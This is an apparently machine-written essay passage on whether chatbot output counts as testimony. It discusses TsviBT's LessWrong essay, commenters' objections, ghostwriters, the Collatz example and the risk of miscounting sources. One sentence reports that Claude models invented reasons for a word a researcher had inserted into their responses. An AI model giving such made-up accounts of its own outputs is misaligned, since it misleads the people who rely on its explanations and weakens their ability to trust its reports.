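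Mallory starts from the premise that a chatbot's sentences are literally meaningless, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye later argued in more detail. One can drop that premise and keep most of the theory. "I think the narrator is lying" could have its ordinary English meaning even if the "I" were fictional, as it is when the butler says "I" in the novel. The reader can assess the chatbot's reason without any pretence, because she can open the book and see whether the employer mentions crying, regardless of who or what told her to look.

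### Standing by one's words

A friend's testimony is useful partly because we can't check everything ourselves. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people should not publish a model's text as though someone had written it.

One difference is that there is no thinker behind a chatbot's text, which TsviBT describes as "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". A person who asserts something implies that she believes it for good reasons, will explain what she means, and will keep thinking about it. If we ask her again next month, she may have found a mistake.

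Several commenters objected. One pointed out that GPT-5, given a difficult scientific task, writes code, corrects itself and looks up what it doesn't know, although it learns nothing lasting from the exchange. TsviBT replied that this is not the kind of investigation that produces new concepts. That claim was about the models of 2025 and has since become much harder to defend. Another commenter described a fantasy game in which the players, acting as magicians, did real thinking in character when they solved a logic puzzle to work out the rules of a magic system. The players already had minds, so the example shows only that playing a part is compatible with thinking.

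In the exchange about the butler, the reader asked for a reason and got one, so TsviBT's further claim that a model's text is not open to inquiry doesn't hold there. The claim is more accurate once somebody has copied the text elsewhere. A person who finds the remark about the butler in a review can ask a chatbot what it meant, but that chatbot will be defending someone else's sentence. Even in the original conversation, a chatbot's explanation may be an invention, as when Claude models made up reasons for a word that a researcher had inserted into their responses.

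TsviBT's other claim is that, whatever we decide about the model, the text is "not your testimony" when you publish it. If the reader pastes the chatbot's first remark into a review under her own name without rereading the chapter, people will assume she noticed what the employer said and thought about it. If one of them challenges her, she won't be able to explain why "lying" is the right word.

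This second claim doesn't depend on whether models have minds. As one commenter observed, nearly the same objection applies to hiring a ghostwriter, who does have a mind. And an accountant who signs a tax return vouches for the figures even if a calculator, which has no mind, added them up. The reader could likewise vouch for the remark about the butler by going back to the chapter and deciding that she agrees. TsviBT thinks that anyone who has checked a surprising text that carefully could write something better herself, but even if she could, she would still be vouching for the remark.

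Sometimes it hardly matters who wrote a text. One commenter compared two imaginary posts. The first contains a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, an unproved claim about whole numbers, and anyone can easily check that it does. The second collects Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. The number is just as valuable if a model wrote the post, but the accounts are worthless if a model made them up. The chatbot's point about the employer is like the number, because anyone with the novel can check it. If the chatbot had added that the scene reminded it of losing its own father, that would have been more like an invented veteran's account.

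The same commenter had worried about some personal memories in a real post that its author wrote with Claude's help. The author then published the original draft, which contained the memories word for word. The memories were the author's own testimony, even though a model had reworked the text around them.

TsviBT also wants to be able to trace a claim to its source. If Bob says that Alice is a cheat and Carol says that she is a liar, they seem to be two witnesses against her, but they count as only one if both are relying on Eve. It is easy to miscount sources in this way with chatbots. If a reader asks three of them about the butler and gets the same answer, all three may be repeating the same few critics, so the reader would do better to reread the chapter.
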